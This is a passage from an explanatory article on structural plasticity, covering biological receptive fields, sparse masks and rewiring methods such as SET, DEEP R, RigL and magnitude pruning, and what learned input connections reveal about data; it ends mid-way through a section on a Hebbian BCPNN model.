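# Structural plasticity in neural networks: how models choose their input connections, and what those connections reveal about the data

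## Receptive fields, masks and rewiring: the terms needed

Structural plasticity means that the set of connections between a network's neurons changes during learning. In the more familiar kind of learning, this set stays the same and only the strengths of the connections change. The term comes from neuroscience, where it covers the growth and loss of synapses, the contacts through which one nerve cell passes signals to another. Engineers apply it to artificial neural networks that lose some of their connections during training and, in many methods, gain others in exchange. Each neuron ends training with a definite set of inputs, and if those inputs are the pixels of an image, anyone can plot them. Some plots show compact patches or edges that resemble a description of what the images contain, but researchers dispute whether they are one. They disagree on whether the exact connections matter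 and come back in a second training run, whether a connection shows what a neuron uses an input for, and whether the method works beyond images and small networks.

### What a neuron computes

A neuron in an artificial network is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes a list of numbers $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias, $b$) and puts the total through a fixed function called the nonlinearity:

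$$y = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j x_j + b\Big)$$

A common choice for $\sigma$ is the rectifier, which leaves positive totals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Without a nonlinearity, a stack of neurons would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and the layer's weight matrix $W$ has one row of weights per neuron. Each layer takes the outputs of the previous layer as its inputs. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) leaves out the bias and writes this as $A_i = \sigma(W_i A_{i-1})$, where $A_0$ is the data. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each in a direction that reduces the network's error on some examples.

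In a fully connected (or dense) layer, every neuron has a weight for every input. A sparse layer lacks most of these connections, and a mask records which ones remain. The mask $M$ is a table of the same shape as $W$, with a one where a connection exists and a zero where it does not. The layer multiplies the two tables entry by entry and then proceeds as before:

$$y = \sigma\big((M \odot W)\,x + b\big)$$

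A neuron's fan-in is the number of ones in its row of the mask $M$, and the layer's sparsity is the fraction of zeros in $M$. Rewiring means changing $M$. In an artificial network, a neuron's receptive field is the set of inputs with a one in its row, often together with the weights on them.

### Ten pixels out of 784

Most of the pictures in this literature come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels. The network receives the image as a list of 784 numbers, row after row, so that the pixel in row $r$ and column $c$ (counting both from zero) sits at position $28r + c$. A dense neuron in the first layer therefore has 784 weights, and folding that list back into 28 rows of 28 gives a picture on the same grid as the digits. The documentation of a widely used software library does this in a few lines of code: scikit-learn's *Visualization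 of MLP weights on MNIST* trains 40 such neurons and draws sixteen of them as grey-scale squares, all on one brightness scale so that a viewer can compare them. (The library stores a neuron's weights as a column of the matrix; the row convention here is the other common one.)

Suppose a neuron with fan-in 10 connects to rows 10 to 14 of column 14 (positions 294, 322, 350, 378 and 406 in the list) and the same rows of column 16 (positions 296, 324, 352, 380 and 408). Its row of the mask holds ten ones and 774 zeros, a sparsity of 98.7%. The weights are +0.5 in column 14 and −0.5 in column 16, the bias is −1, and the nonlinearity is the rectifier.

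A bright vertical stroke one pixel wide down column 14 gives a weighted sum of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The bias brings it to 1.5, which is the neuron's output. A broad stroke that covers both columns gives 2.5 − 2.5 − 1 = −1, which the rectifier turns into zero. A horizontal stroke along row 12 touches one positive and one negative weight, so the total is again −1 and the output is zero. So the neuron responds to a thin vertical stroke in one place.

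Drawn as a picture, the mask is two short parallel bars of five pixels each. A picture of the weights also shows that one bar is bright and the other dark. If all ten weights were +0.5, the mask would be the same, but the neuron would respond most to the broad stroke that it ignored before.

### Receptive fields in the visual cortex

Hartline introduced the idea of a receptive field in 1938 for cells of the retina. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, applied it to the striate cortex, the area where visual signals first reach the cortex. They used fine electrodes to record the firing of single cells in 24 anaesthetised cats while shining small spots of light on the retina. They marked a place as excitatory if a spot there raised the firing rate, and as inhibitory if it suppressed firing or set off a burst when the light went out. Studying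 one cell thoroughly took two to nine hours, and they describe 45 such cells.

One cell had a vertical strip, about 1 degree of visual angle wide and 4 degrees long, where light inhibited it, with excitatory areas on either side. Another had the opposite arrangement, an excitatory strip between inhibitory areas. It fired strongly when a vertical slit of light covered the strip, but did not respond to a horizontal slit or to a large spot covering the whole field, because these also lit the inhibitory areas. The ten-pixel neuron above is a simplified version of this second cell.

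Three years later Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, defined a cell's receptive field as the region of the retina, or of the visual field, where stimuli can influence its firing. They classed 233 of 303 cortical cells as "simple", meaning that they could use a map of the cell's excitatory and inhibitory regions to predict, at least qualitatively, how it would respond to spots of other shapes. They classed the other 70 as "complex" because they either could not map the cell with small spots or could not predict its responses from the map. The count of simple cells may be too high, since they studied 117 of them mainly with moving stimuli and allowed that further work might have shown some to be complex.

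Physiologists use "receptive field" to mean a record of a neuron's responses, while engineers use it to mean a list of the neuron's connections. The two nearly coincide for a first-layer neuron that takes a weighted sum of pixels, but they can differ when other neurons lie between the input and the neuron, as with complex cells. A mask specifies a neuron's inputs, which may not be enough to predict what the neuron does.

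### Why neuroscientists separate wiring from weights

Mathematically, a missing connection behaves like a connection of weight zero, so we can describe any rewiring as some weights becoming zero and others becoming nonzero. Neuroscientists still distinguish rewiring from changes in weight, partly because only a small fraction of the possible connections between cortical neurons exist. A neuron that can swap partners can therefore form many different arrangements of connections.

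A neuron's choice of inputs can hold more information than its weights. If each weight of the ten-pixel neuron can take only four values, it holds 2 bits, and the ten together hold 20. There are about 2.3 × 10²² ways to pick ten pixels out of 784, so the choice of pixels holds 74 bits. A nerve cell with ten contacts and only 100 candidate partners still has some 17 trillion possible choices, or 44 bits. The argument is strongest when weights are coarse. Some experiments hint that synapses have only a few stable strengths, though this is contested. The argument is weaker in a computer, where ten 32-bit weights nominally hold 320 bits. Because a cell could not try all 17 trillion groups of partners, learning by rewiring needs some rule for guessing which connections are worth trying.

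A zero weight and a missing connection also behave differently over time. Fauth, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewiring of adult neural networks*, define structural plasticity as the creation of new synapses or the complete removal of old ones. They accept that removing a synapse and setting its strength to zero give, to a first approximation, the same network at that moment, but argue that the equivalence does not last. The same is true of artificial networks. The next training step can move a weight away from zero, but a connection absent from the mask stays at zero until the mask changes. Fauth and colleagues add that synapses use energy, both in brains and on specialised chips, so a network cannot keep all of them.

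Katya Tsimring, Mriganka Sur and colleagues measured rewiring in the brains of young mice during the critical period, the days in which vision through both eyes matures. According to a July 2025 account from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, they imaged 793 dendritic spines, the small protrusions that house individual synapses, on 14 neurons of the visual cortex at roughly days 1, 5 and 10. By day 5, 32% of the spines seen on day 1 had gone, and 24% of those present were new. Between days 5 and 10, the corresponding figures were 27% and 24%. Only 40% of the original spines survived to day 10.

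Spines were more likely to last if they were more active, and if they responded to the same line orientation as the cell body. A computer model of a neuron with rules of this kind reproduced these trends, so such rules would be enough to produce them, but the brain may not rely on them alone. The sample was also small, and only four of the 13 neurons that first responded to the visual stimuli still did on day 10, so the neurons' own responses were changing along with their connections.

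Synapses continue to form and disappear in adult brains. In one study collected in *Rewiring the connectome*, animals learned to reach for seeds. New spines appeared on neurons of their motor cortex within hours, and after two days elimination also rose, which kept the total in balance. Fauth and colleagues report that synapses on larger spines, which tend to be stronger, are also more stable. Many engineering methods similarly hold the number of connections constant and remove those with the smallest weights. The resemblance is loose, since biologists cannot yet predict where and when a synapse will form or disappear. Fauth and colleagues treat both events as random, with probabilities that depend on known factors.

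### From edge-like fields to sparse networks

For decades after the cat recordings it was unclear why cortical cells should have fields shaped like short strips and edges. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, proposed that the shapes follow from the statistics of natural images. They wrote each image patch $I$ as a sum of learned patterns $\phi_i$, each multiplied by a coefficient $a_i$ that varies from one image to the next, and searched for the patterns that minimise

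$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{s}\right)$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing the patch. The second is a penalty, for instance $S(u) = \log(1+u^2)$, that is lower when a few coefficients represent the patch than when many do; $s$ is a scale and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The procedure learned 192 patterns from 16-by-16-pixel patches of ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. The great majority covered a small part of the patch, had an orientation and captured detail at one scale, much like the receptive fields of simple cells.

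Olshausen and Field also compared receptive fields in both senses of the term. The patterns serve as the feedforward weights of the model's units. When they mapped the same units with single-pixel spots, as a physiologist would, the resulting fields were very similar to the weights. They attributed the remaining difference to the penalty, which makes units more selective.

The word "sparse" has changed meaning since then. In their paper it describes activity: few units are on for any one image, though each pattern still has a value for every pixel. In today's sparse networks it means that most of the possible connections are absent. Fauth and colleagues list what engineers might take from structural plasticity. They cite work by LeCun and colleagues from 1989 on improving a network's architecture, and 2018 papers by Bellec, Kappel and colleagues and by Frankle and Carbin among the efforts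 to save energy. Researchers developed these methods to make networks smaller or more efficient, and the idea that the surviving connections may also be worth studying was a by-product.

### A network without a map of the image

A compact receptive field is remarkable only if the network's design did not impose it. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, applies small filters to neighbouring pixels across the whole picture, so its receptive fields are local whatever it learns. A fully connected network has no such constraint. In the permutation-invariant setting, the network must treat its input as an unstructured vector. *Adversarial Feature Learning* (2016) specifies this setting for MNIST, where each digit becomes a vector of 784 numbers.

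Position plays no part in such a network, as the training arithmetic shows. For one neuron, with total $z = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$ and error $L$, gradient descent changes a weight by

$$\Delta w_j = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,x_j$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The factor $\partial L/\partial z$ is the same for all the neuron's inputs, so what distinguishes one weight's update from another's is the value of its pixel, and the pixel's place in the grid appears nowhere. Shuffle the pixels of every image in the same way, shuffle the starting weights to match, and training runs exactly as before with the labels changed. A sparse network has the same property as long as its starting mask is random and its rule for rewiring makes no use of distance.

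*Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) applied the same fixed shuffle to the pixels of every MNIST training and test image. This left the accuracy of a fully connected network almost unchanged throughout training. On the shuffled images, that network also did better than a convolutional one at every point in training, presumably because small filters are of little use when neighbouring pixels were not neighbours in the original image.

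*From Dependence to Causation* (2016) notes that permutation-invariant methods ignore the local dependence between neighbouring pixels. The designer doesn't supply that dependence, but it is still in the data, because two pixels that were usually bright together before the shuffle are usually bright together after it. A network that ends up connected to a compact patch of pixels must have found the patch through such regularities. The viewer restores the grid only afterwards, by folding the 784 numbers into a square. Locality that emerges in this setting is therefore a discovery, whereas a convolutional network has locality built in. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022), fully connected networks developed locality when trained on data with local structure beyond what means and pairwise correlations capture. Earlier attempts had needed specially designed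 penalties on the weights.

"Permutation invariance" also has a second meaning. In *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, it means that reordering a network's hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the network's output. Neuron 17 in one training run therefore has no particular relation to neuron 17 in the next, so anyone comparing receptive fields across runs has to match the neurons first.

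### Data, model or training rule

What appears in a picture of learned connections can come from at least three sources: the data, the learning rule and the model's architecture. Olshausen and Field ran their procedure on artificial images built from isolated pixels, gratings or small oriented ripples, and it recovered the ingredients each time, so those pictures reflected the data. They also examined principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance in the data and depend only on pairwise correlations. On natural scenes these components spread over the whole patch, and noise with the same amplitude spectrum gave components that looked identical, because the learning rule limited what could appear. In a convolutional network, the architecture makes connections local before training begins. The length of training also affects the picture. scikit-learn notes that its weight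 pictures would look much smoother after a longer run on the same digits.

A picture of learned connections can be evidence about the data, the model or the training rule. It is evidence about the data to the extent that different data, with the same model and rule, would have produced a different picture.

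## How networks trained by gradient descent rewire their inputs

Most methods that rewire a network during gradient descent start from a random mask that contains a small share of the possible connections, often a few per cent. They train the weights on those connections for some number of steps, delete the weakest connections, create the same number of new ones elsewhere, and repeat. This is called dynamic sparse training. It is usually compared with static sparse training, in which the random mask never changes.

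"Weakest" usually means "with the weight closest to zero". Removing input $j$ changes a neuron's total by $w_j x_j$, so if all inputs have similar ranges, as pixels do, removing the smallest weights changes the output least. Choosing new connections is harder, because an absent connection has no weight to judge it by. The methods differ mostly in how they choose new connections.

### Sparse Evolutionary Training

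Mocanu, Mocanu and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable Training of Artificial Neural Networks with Adaptive Sparse Connectivity*, make it at random. Their method, Sparse Evolutionary Training (SET), begins by giving each possible connection between a layer of $n^{k-1}$ neurons and the next layer of $n^k$ neurons the same probability of existing:

$$p = \frac{\varepsilon\,(n^k + n^{k-1})}{n^k\,n^{k-1}}$$

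The constant $\varepsilon$ sets the sparsity. The expected number of connections is $\varepsilon(n^k + n^{k-1})$, which grows with the sum of the two layer sizes, whereas the number in a dense layer is their product. Mocanu and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 20$ for classifiers. With that value, a layer connecting 784 pixels to 1,000 neurons starts with about 35,700 of 784,000 possible connections (4.6%), or about 36 inputs per neuron.

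After each epoch (one pass through the training data), SET removes the 30% of positive weights closest to zero and the 30% of negative weights closest to zero. It then adds the same number of connections in random places, except after the last epoch, when it adds none. In the example above, about 10,700 connections change in every epoch.

Mocanu and colleagues tested SET on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, by replacing the dense layers at the top of a convolutional network. The best accuracy during training was 90.02% with SET, 88.26% with a fixed random mask and 87.48% with dense layers. The 1.8-point gap between the two sparse networks measures what rewiring contributed. Dropping connections at random reduced accuracy dramatically, and a network that dropped its largest weights did no better than a random classifier.

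SET does not fix the fan-in of each neuron. When one neuron loses a connection, the replacement may go to any neuron in the layer, so some receptive fields grow while others shrink. In 70 of the 99 runs of one experiment, the distribution of connections across hidden neurons moved from the bell shape of a random mask towards a power law, in which a few neurons have very many connections. The statistical test used is weak evidence for that exact shape, but receptive fields from one network can still differ a good deal in size.

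### DEEP R

Bellec, Kappel and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Rewiring*, did away with the fixed quota of drops. In their algorithm, DEEP R, every possible connection $k$ has a sign $s_k$, either +1 or −1, which never changes, and a parameter $\theta_k$. While $\theta_k$ is zero or more, the connection is active and its weight is $w_k = s_k\theta_k$. When $\theta_k$ falls below zero, the connection becomes dormant and its weight is zero. Each training step updates the active connections by

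$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial \theta_k} - \eta\alpha + \sqrt{2\eta T}\,\nu_k$$

where $E$ is the error and $\eta$ the step size. The first change is the usual gradient step. The second is a constant pull towards zero, whose strength is $\alpha$. The third is random noise: $\nu_k$ is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, and $T$, the temperature, controls its size. For every connection that has just become dormant, the algorithm picks a dormant one at random, each with equal probability, and activates it with $\theta = 0$. Exactly $K$ connections are therefore active after every step.

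A connection with sign −1 and $\theta = 0.003$ has a weight of −0.003. If the next update would move the weight to +0.001, ordinary gradient descent lets it change sign, whereas DEEP R removes the connection and activates another one elsewhere. A connection near zero survives only if the data push $\theta$ upwards by more than $\alpha$ on average, so $\alpha$ determines how useful a connection has to be to be kept. This may be why Bellec and colleagues found that values of $\alpha$ ten times too high or too low typically reduced accuracy substantially.

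The fixed signs restrict which receptive fields can form. The ten-pixel stroke detector described earlier needs five positive and five negative weights in particular places. If the signs are random, a neuron can form that detector only if all ten signs match, which happens on average in one neuron in 1,024.

Bellec and colleagues proved that, with this noise, DEEP R keeps moving among networks with $K$ connections in the long run. The probability of visiting a network increases with how well it fits the data and with a prior preference for small weights. A mask from DEEP R is therefore one draw from a distribution, and rewiring continues after accuracy levels off, as they observed. The noise can be tiny in practice. Their MNIST run used $\alpha = 10^{-4}$ and $T = \tfrac{\eta}{2}\times 10^{-12}$, which makes the noise in one step about a hundredth of the constant pull. Knight, Senk and Nowotny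 (2025), in *A flexible framework for structural plasticity in GPU-accelerated sparse spiking neural networks*, omit the noise. With little or no noise, exploration comes from the random reactivation.

On MNIST, DEEP R reached 96.3% accuracy, less than 2% below the dense network. It used 1% of the connections, or about 2,700 weights, in a network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons. A fixed random mask did surprisingly well at around 10% connectivity, possibly because MNIST images are so redundant. This matters when interpreting which pixels a network connects to, because a task on which almost any mask works puts little pressure on the network to choose its pixels carefully.

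In another MNIST experiment, Bellec and colleagues reassigned the digits to different output neurons after every epoch. Accuracy recovered after each change and rose from one change to the next. The weights in the first hidden layer changed less between epochs than those in later layers. Bellec and colleagues suggest that the early layers had learned features that were useful whatever the labels were. If so, the images shaped these connections more than the task did.

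### RigL

The gradient for an absent connection is $\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}x_j$, the same product that drives ordinary weight updates, and both factors exist whether or not the connection does. A large value means that adding a little weight there would reduce the error quickly. *Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2019) introduced RigL, a method that grows the absent connections with the largest gradients.

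Every 100 training steps, RigL drops a fraction $f(t)$ of the connections in each layer, choosing the smallest weights, and grows the same number. The new weights start at zero, so they do not alter the output until training moves them. A connection that RigL has just dropped is also a candidate for regrowth. The fraction shrinks over time:

$$f(t) = \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T_{\text{end}}}\right)$$

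Here $\alpha$ is the initial fraction, 0.3 by default, and $T_{\text{end}}$ is the step at which rewiring stops, roughly three quarters of the way through training. In the experiments on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), $T_{\text{end}}$ was step 25,000 of 32,000. RigL replaced 30% of the connections at the outset, 15% at step 12,500 and about 4% at step 18,750. The mask then stayed fixed for the last 7,000 steps, whereas a DEEP R mask does not become final in this way.

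Calculating the gradients for absent connections takes as much computation as for a dense network, but by default it happens only once every 100 steps. Evci and colleagues point out that total computation stays proportional to the number of connections as long as the interval is longer than $1/(1-s)$ steps, where $s$ is the sparsity. This threshold is ten steps at 90% sparsity and 100 steps at 99%, equal to the default interval.

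They compared the methods on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers. The dense network classified 76.8% of ImageNet's test images correctly.

| Method | Accuracy, 80% sparse | Accuracy, 90% sparse | Training cost at 90%, dense = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random mask | 70.6% | 65.8% | 0.10 |
| Smaller dense network with as many weights | 72.1% | 68.9% | 0.12 |
| SET | 72.9% | 69.6% | 0.10 |
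| RigL | 74.6% | 72.0% | 0.10 |
| RigL, five times as many steps | 76.6% | 75.7% | 0.52 |
| Gradual pruning of a dense network | 75.6% | 73.9% | 0.51 |

Rewiring connections at random recovered part of the accuracy lost with a fixed mask, and choosing new connections by gradient recovered more. With longer training, RigL overtook pruning using about the same amount of computation. But when predicting text one character at a time, RigL did worse than pruning, though it beat the other sparse methods.

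Evci and colleagues also looked at why a fixed mask does worse, and found that it can leave a network stuck in a poor solution for lack of connections. They took a network trained with a fixed mask and a better network obtained by pruning, and measured the error along paths between their weights. On a straight line, and on the best curve they could find using only the two networks' own connections, the error rose steeply before it fell. When the path could pass through all the weights of the dense network, the error fell almost steadily. In line with this, RigL escaped the poor solution when started from it, while further training with the fixed mask did not.

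These experiments provide little evidence about receptive fields on pixels. When Evci and colleagues gave all the other layers the same sparsity, they kept the first layer dense, because making it sparse harms accuracy and saves almost nothing. Bellec and colleagues also kept the first layer dense in their convolutional network for CIFAR-10. Most of the evidence on which pixels a rewired network connects to comes from small, fully connected networks.

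### Iterative magnitude pruning

Iterative magnitude pruning also produces a sparse network, but it only removes connections. *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification* (2019) describes each round as training the network, removing a fixed fraction of the weights, those with the smallest magnitudes, and resetting the rest to their values before training. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) gives 20% as the typical fraction. At 30% per round, ten rounds leave $0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$ of the weights. In a first layer on MNIST, each neuron would then keep connections to an average of 22 of the 784 pixels.

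Frankle and Carbin used the procedure in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) to support their conjecture that a dense network with random starting weights contains a much smaller network which, trained alone from the same starting weights, reaches the same test accuracy in no more steps. They called this smaller network a winning ticket. Evci and colleagues recount that in larger networks the weights have to be reset to the values they had after several thousand training steps instead of their starting values.

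Because the network starts dense, the procedure tests every possible connection. It never restores a connection pruned in an early round, though, even if that connection would have become useful once others were gone. The procedure also takes a lot of computation. Ten rounds of training and pruning, followed by a final round of training, make eleven training runs, the first of them on the full network. If the hardware could skip absent connections, these would take about as much computation as 3.3 dense runs. Ordinary hardware cannot, so the total is closer to eleven.

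Starting weights influence which connections survive pruning. An appendix to *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* reports that weights that begin small stay small and get pruned, except in the first hidden layer of networks trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. That is the layer whose receptive fields people usually plot. Training still adds information that the starting weights lack. When Frankle and Carbin pruned the smallest weights before any training, the network performed worse than one they had pruned after training and then given new random weights.

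### Why random growth still concentrates connections on useful inputs

SET and DEEP R place new connections without regard to the data, but their masks do not stay random. Mocanu and colleagues counted each pixel's connections in a network that learned to model MNIST digits without labels. The counts were random at the start, but by the end of training, pixels in the centre, where the digits appear, had many connections and pixels at the edges had few or none.

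Selection happens when the network drops its weak connections. A pixel at the edge of an MNIST image is nearly always black, so $x_j = 0$, and the weight update, which is proportional to $x_j$, is also zero. A new connection to such a pixel stays as weak as it began, and the next drop is likely to remove it. A connection to a central pixel receives updates, and if they push the weight in the same direction from image to image, the weight grows and the connection survives. Random growth keeps adding both kinds of connection, but the useful ones last longer.

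A simplified calculation, for illustration only and not a published result, shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that $N_u$ inputs are useful and $N_x$ are useless, out of $N$ in all. In each round the algorithm drops a fraction $d$ of the connections to useful inputs and a fraction $kd$ of the connections to useless ones. It then places $G$ new connections at random, where $G$ is the number it has just dropped. Slots are far from full, meaning that no input is anywhere near having a connection to every neuron, so each input receives new connections at the same rate. The number of connections $C_u$ to useful inputs and the number $C_x$ to useless ones stop changing when gains equal losses:

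$$G\,\frac{N_u}{N} = d\,C_u, \qquad G\,\frac{N_x}{N} = k\,d\,C_x$$

Dividing one equation by the other gives

$$\frac{C_u}{C_x} = k\,\frac{N_u}{N_x}$$

With 1,000 inputs, 100 of them useful, and $k = 9$, the ratio of connections on useful inputs to connections on useless ones is 9 × 100/900 = 1. A layer with 1,000 connections therefore has 500 on useful inputs and 500 on useless ones. On average, each useful input has 5 connections and each useless one has about 0.56, compared with 1 for every input under a random mask.

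How fast this happens depends on the drop rates. If the algorithm drops 5% of the useful connections and 45% of the useless ones in each round, the number of useful connections rises from 100 to 136 in the first round. The gap between this number and its limit of 500 halves about every seven rounds, so there are about 460 useful connections after 25 rounds.

The picture also depends on when it is drawn. At the balance point, this layer replaces 250 of its 1,000 connections in every round, so a picture drawn just after growth includes 250 untrained connections. Because SET ends with a drop, the same layer would finish with 475 connections to useful inputs and 275 to useless ones. The contrast per input would be about 16 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 before the drop.

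Even at the balance point, half of the connections in the example contribute nothing. Real networks also seem to have many connections that do little. In *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers whose three sparse layers had 1% of the possible connections, then deleted connections, weakest first, without retraining. In networks trained with random regrowth, they could remove up to about 80% of the connections without a critical loss of accuracy.

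The calculation fits what Mocanu and colleagues found when they changed the drop rule. Dropping connections at random corresponds to $k = 1$, which leaves them spread evenly. Dropping the largest weights pushes $k$ below one, so the network removes the connections it most needs. In a real network, $k$ would not be constant. Once several neurons connect to the same pixel, another connection to it adds less, so its weight stays smaller and the drop rate for that pixel rises. The calculation also assumes that a small weight means a useless input.

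Growing connections by gradient adds a second source of selection. If useful inputs also gain connections $g$ times as often as useless ones, the ratio becomes $g\,k\,N_u/N_x$. With $g = 5$ and the other numbers unchanged, 833 of the 1,000 connections would go to useful inputs.

### What each growth rule can and cannot find

Random growth can eventually reach every connection, but it takes a long time to find a particular one. In the SET example with 784 pixels and 1,000 neurons, a given absent connection has a 1.4% chance of appearing in each epoch, so it takes about 70 epochs to appear on average. A given pixel, however, gains about 14 new connections across the layer in every epoch, so the number of connections per pixel can settle long before each neuron has been connected to most of the pixels. With random growth, a map of connections per pixel is therefore more reliable than the receptive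 field of any one neuron.

The gradient rule finds an input much faster than random growth does when that input is useful by itself. It measures how the error would respond to one new weight with everything else held fixed, so it can miss inputs that are useful only in combination. Suppose the right answer is the product of two inputs, each of which is +1 or −1 at random. Neither input alone helps predict the answer. For a neuron connected to neither, the average gradient on both absent connections is zero, so RigL will add them only if their gradients are large by chance in the sample of images it uses. If one input is already connected, the gradient on the other can become large, because the rectifier switches the neuron on for some values of the first input and off for others. But until the second is added, nothing makes the first input's weight grow, and the next drop may remove it. Random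 growth can add both at once by luck, though a neuron with ten random pixels out of 784 has a particular pair only about once in 6,800 cases.

Atashgahi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Power of Sparse Neural Networks for Feature Selection*, compared the two rules, SET and RigL, on 18 data sets, including images, text and gene measurements. They ranked the inputs of each trained network by importance, kept the top 100 and trained a separate classifier on those alone. The inputs chosen with SET generally gave higher accuracy. On BASEHOCK, a text collection with 4,862 inputs, accuracy was 94.3% with SET and 86.7% with RigL when both networks were 95% sparse. On the text collections, RigL's choices got worse beyond 50% sparsity, while SET's kept improving. RigL matched or beat SET on three small image data sets. It also did better overall on Madelon, an artificial data set with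 a lot of noise, although sparsity generally made the results there worse.

RigL produced a more accurate ResNet-50 than SET but was not a better guide to which inputs matter. This may be because, when a network has few connections, growth by gradient keeps selecting the same inputs and leaves the others untested. If so, a blank area in a RigL mask is weaker evidence of useless inputs than a blank area in a SET mask after long training.

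Several recent rules try to do better than random growth without calculating gradients for absent connections. *Neuro-inspired Ensemble-to-Ensemble Communication Primitives for Sparse and Efficient ANNs* (2025) uses a Hebbian rule, which adds connections between neurons that are active together. The paper reports that this generally worked better than random growth on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. But when connections were dropped at random, Hebbian growth reached 72.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and random growth reached 72.5%.

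Sulyok and colleagues tested a rule that scores each absent link by how likely it seems from the pattern of existing links, a technique called link prediction, and adds the highest-scoring links. It uses neither gradients nor activity. On four data sets of digits, letters and clothing, the rule brought accuracy close to its final level in considerably fewer epochs than random regrowth did. Final accuracy was about the same, apart from a slight advantage on one set. Such a rule reinforces the mask's existing structure. It also has little information for scoring new links to an input that has lost all its links.

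*Gradual Capacity Growth for Sparse Network Discovery* (2025) adds connections instead of pruning them. The method starts from a very sparse network and increases its density by a fixed proportion in each round, so a ratio of 0.3 would take it from 1% to 10% in nine rounds. It trains only briefly between rounds, on the grounds that early training gives stronger and more consistent signals about which connections to add. The paper reports that networks grown this way performed about as well as networks grown after longer training. If early signals are enough, the choice of connections may reflect the simplest regularities in the data more than the finer ones that a network learns later.

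### What rewiring costs in practice

Most of the savings reported in this literature are counts of arithmetic operations. Atashgahi and colleagues note that many implementations only simulate sparsity by storing the whole weight matrix and applying a mask to it, because current hardware is not built for sparse matrices. A network with 1% of its connections can therefore take as long to train as a dense one.

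Knight and colleagues built a version of DEEP R for graphics processors that stores only the existing connections. For each sending neuron, the program keeps a list of the neurons it connects to, with spare room at the end. To delete a connection, the program moves the last entry of the list into the gap. To add one, it writes a new entry at the end. Neither operation requires rebuilding the lists in memory. The program also keeps two tables with one bit for each possible connection. One table records the connection's fixed sign, and the other records whether it exists. For a layer of 784 by 1,000 neurons, each table takes about 98 kilobytes, compared with 3.1 megabytes for the full matrix of 32-bit weights. The tables still grow with the number of possible connections, so they would use a lot of memory in very large layers.

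They used it to train spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses as nerve cells do, to recognise hand gestures recorded by a special camera. Rewiring took less than 1% of the training time. The sparse networks trained up to ten times faster than dense ones and matched their accuracy with 90 times fewer parameters.

The growth rule itself takes time to compute. In the experiments of Sulyok and colleagues, each mask change took about half as long with random regrowth as with link prediction, which offsets part of link prediction's advantage of needing fewer epochs. Fauth and colleagues add that the field has no common benchmark for comparing simulation technologies for structural plasticity, so one group's speed figures are hard to compare with another's.

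Changing the mask can also disturb training. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) tested SET and RigL on a language model with 350 million weights and found that both often did worse than a fixed random mask, especially when few connections remained. The error jumped after each mask change, which can slow learning. A version with added steps to stabilise training did better than SET at every density tested.

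## How networks with local learning rules rewire their inputs

SET, DEEP R and RigL all train their weights by backpropagation, which passes the network's error back from the output through every layer to work out each weight's share of it. Brains have no obvious way of doing this. A local learning rule changes a connection using only the activity of the two neurons it joins and whatever the connection stores about its own past. Most local rules are Hebbian, meaning they strengthen connections between neurons that are active together. Some also need no labels, so no classification task shapes the receptive fields.

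### Groups of competing units

Ravichandran, Lansner and Herman (2024), in *Unsupervised representation learning with Hebbian synaptic and structural plasticity*, built a network that learns both its weights and its mask in this way. It is a version of the Bayesian Confidence Propagation Neural Network (BCPNN), a family of cortex models dating from 1989. The hidden layer consists of groups of 100 units, and the units within a group compete. On MNIST, each pixel is also a group, made up of one unit for "on" and one for "off", whose activities add up to one.

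For unit $k$ of hidden group $j$, the network computes a total $s_{jk}$ and turns it into an activity $\pi_{jk}$:

$$s_{jk} = b_{jk} + \sum_i c_{ij} \sum_m \pi_{im}\, w_{imjk}, \qquad \pi_{jk} = \frac{e^{s_{jk}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{jl}}}$$

Here $i$ runs over the pixels, $m$ over the two units of a pixel, and $c_{ij}$ is the mask. The second formula makes the activities in a group add up to one, so a unit can become more active only if others become less active. In practice, one unit in each group has nearly all of the group's activity for any given image.

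The mask has one entry for each pair of a pixel and a group, so all 100 units of a group share one receptive field and differ only in their weights. In *Brain-like approaches to unsupervised learning of hidden representations*, Ravichandran, Lansner and Herman (2020) plotted the receptive fields and the weights. The groups' fields were compact patches that together covered the image, while the weights of single units within a patch looked like assorted lines and strokes. In this network, then, the mask shows which part of the image a group receives, but only the weights show which features its units respond to.

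The weights come from counting. For every pixel unit and hidden unit, the network keeps a running average of how often each is active and how often both are active together. Each new image makes up 0.01% of the average, so the averages reach back over roughly the last 10,000 images. The weight is

$$w_{imjk} = \log \frac{p_{imjk}}{p_{im}\,p_{jk}}$$

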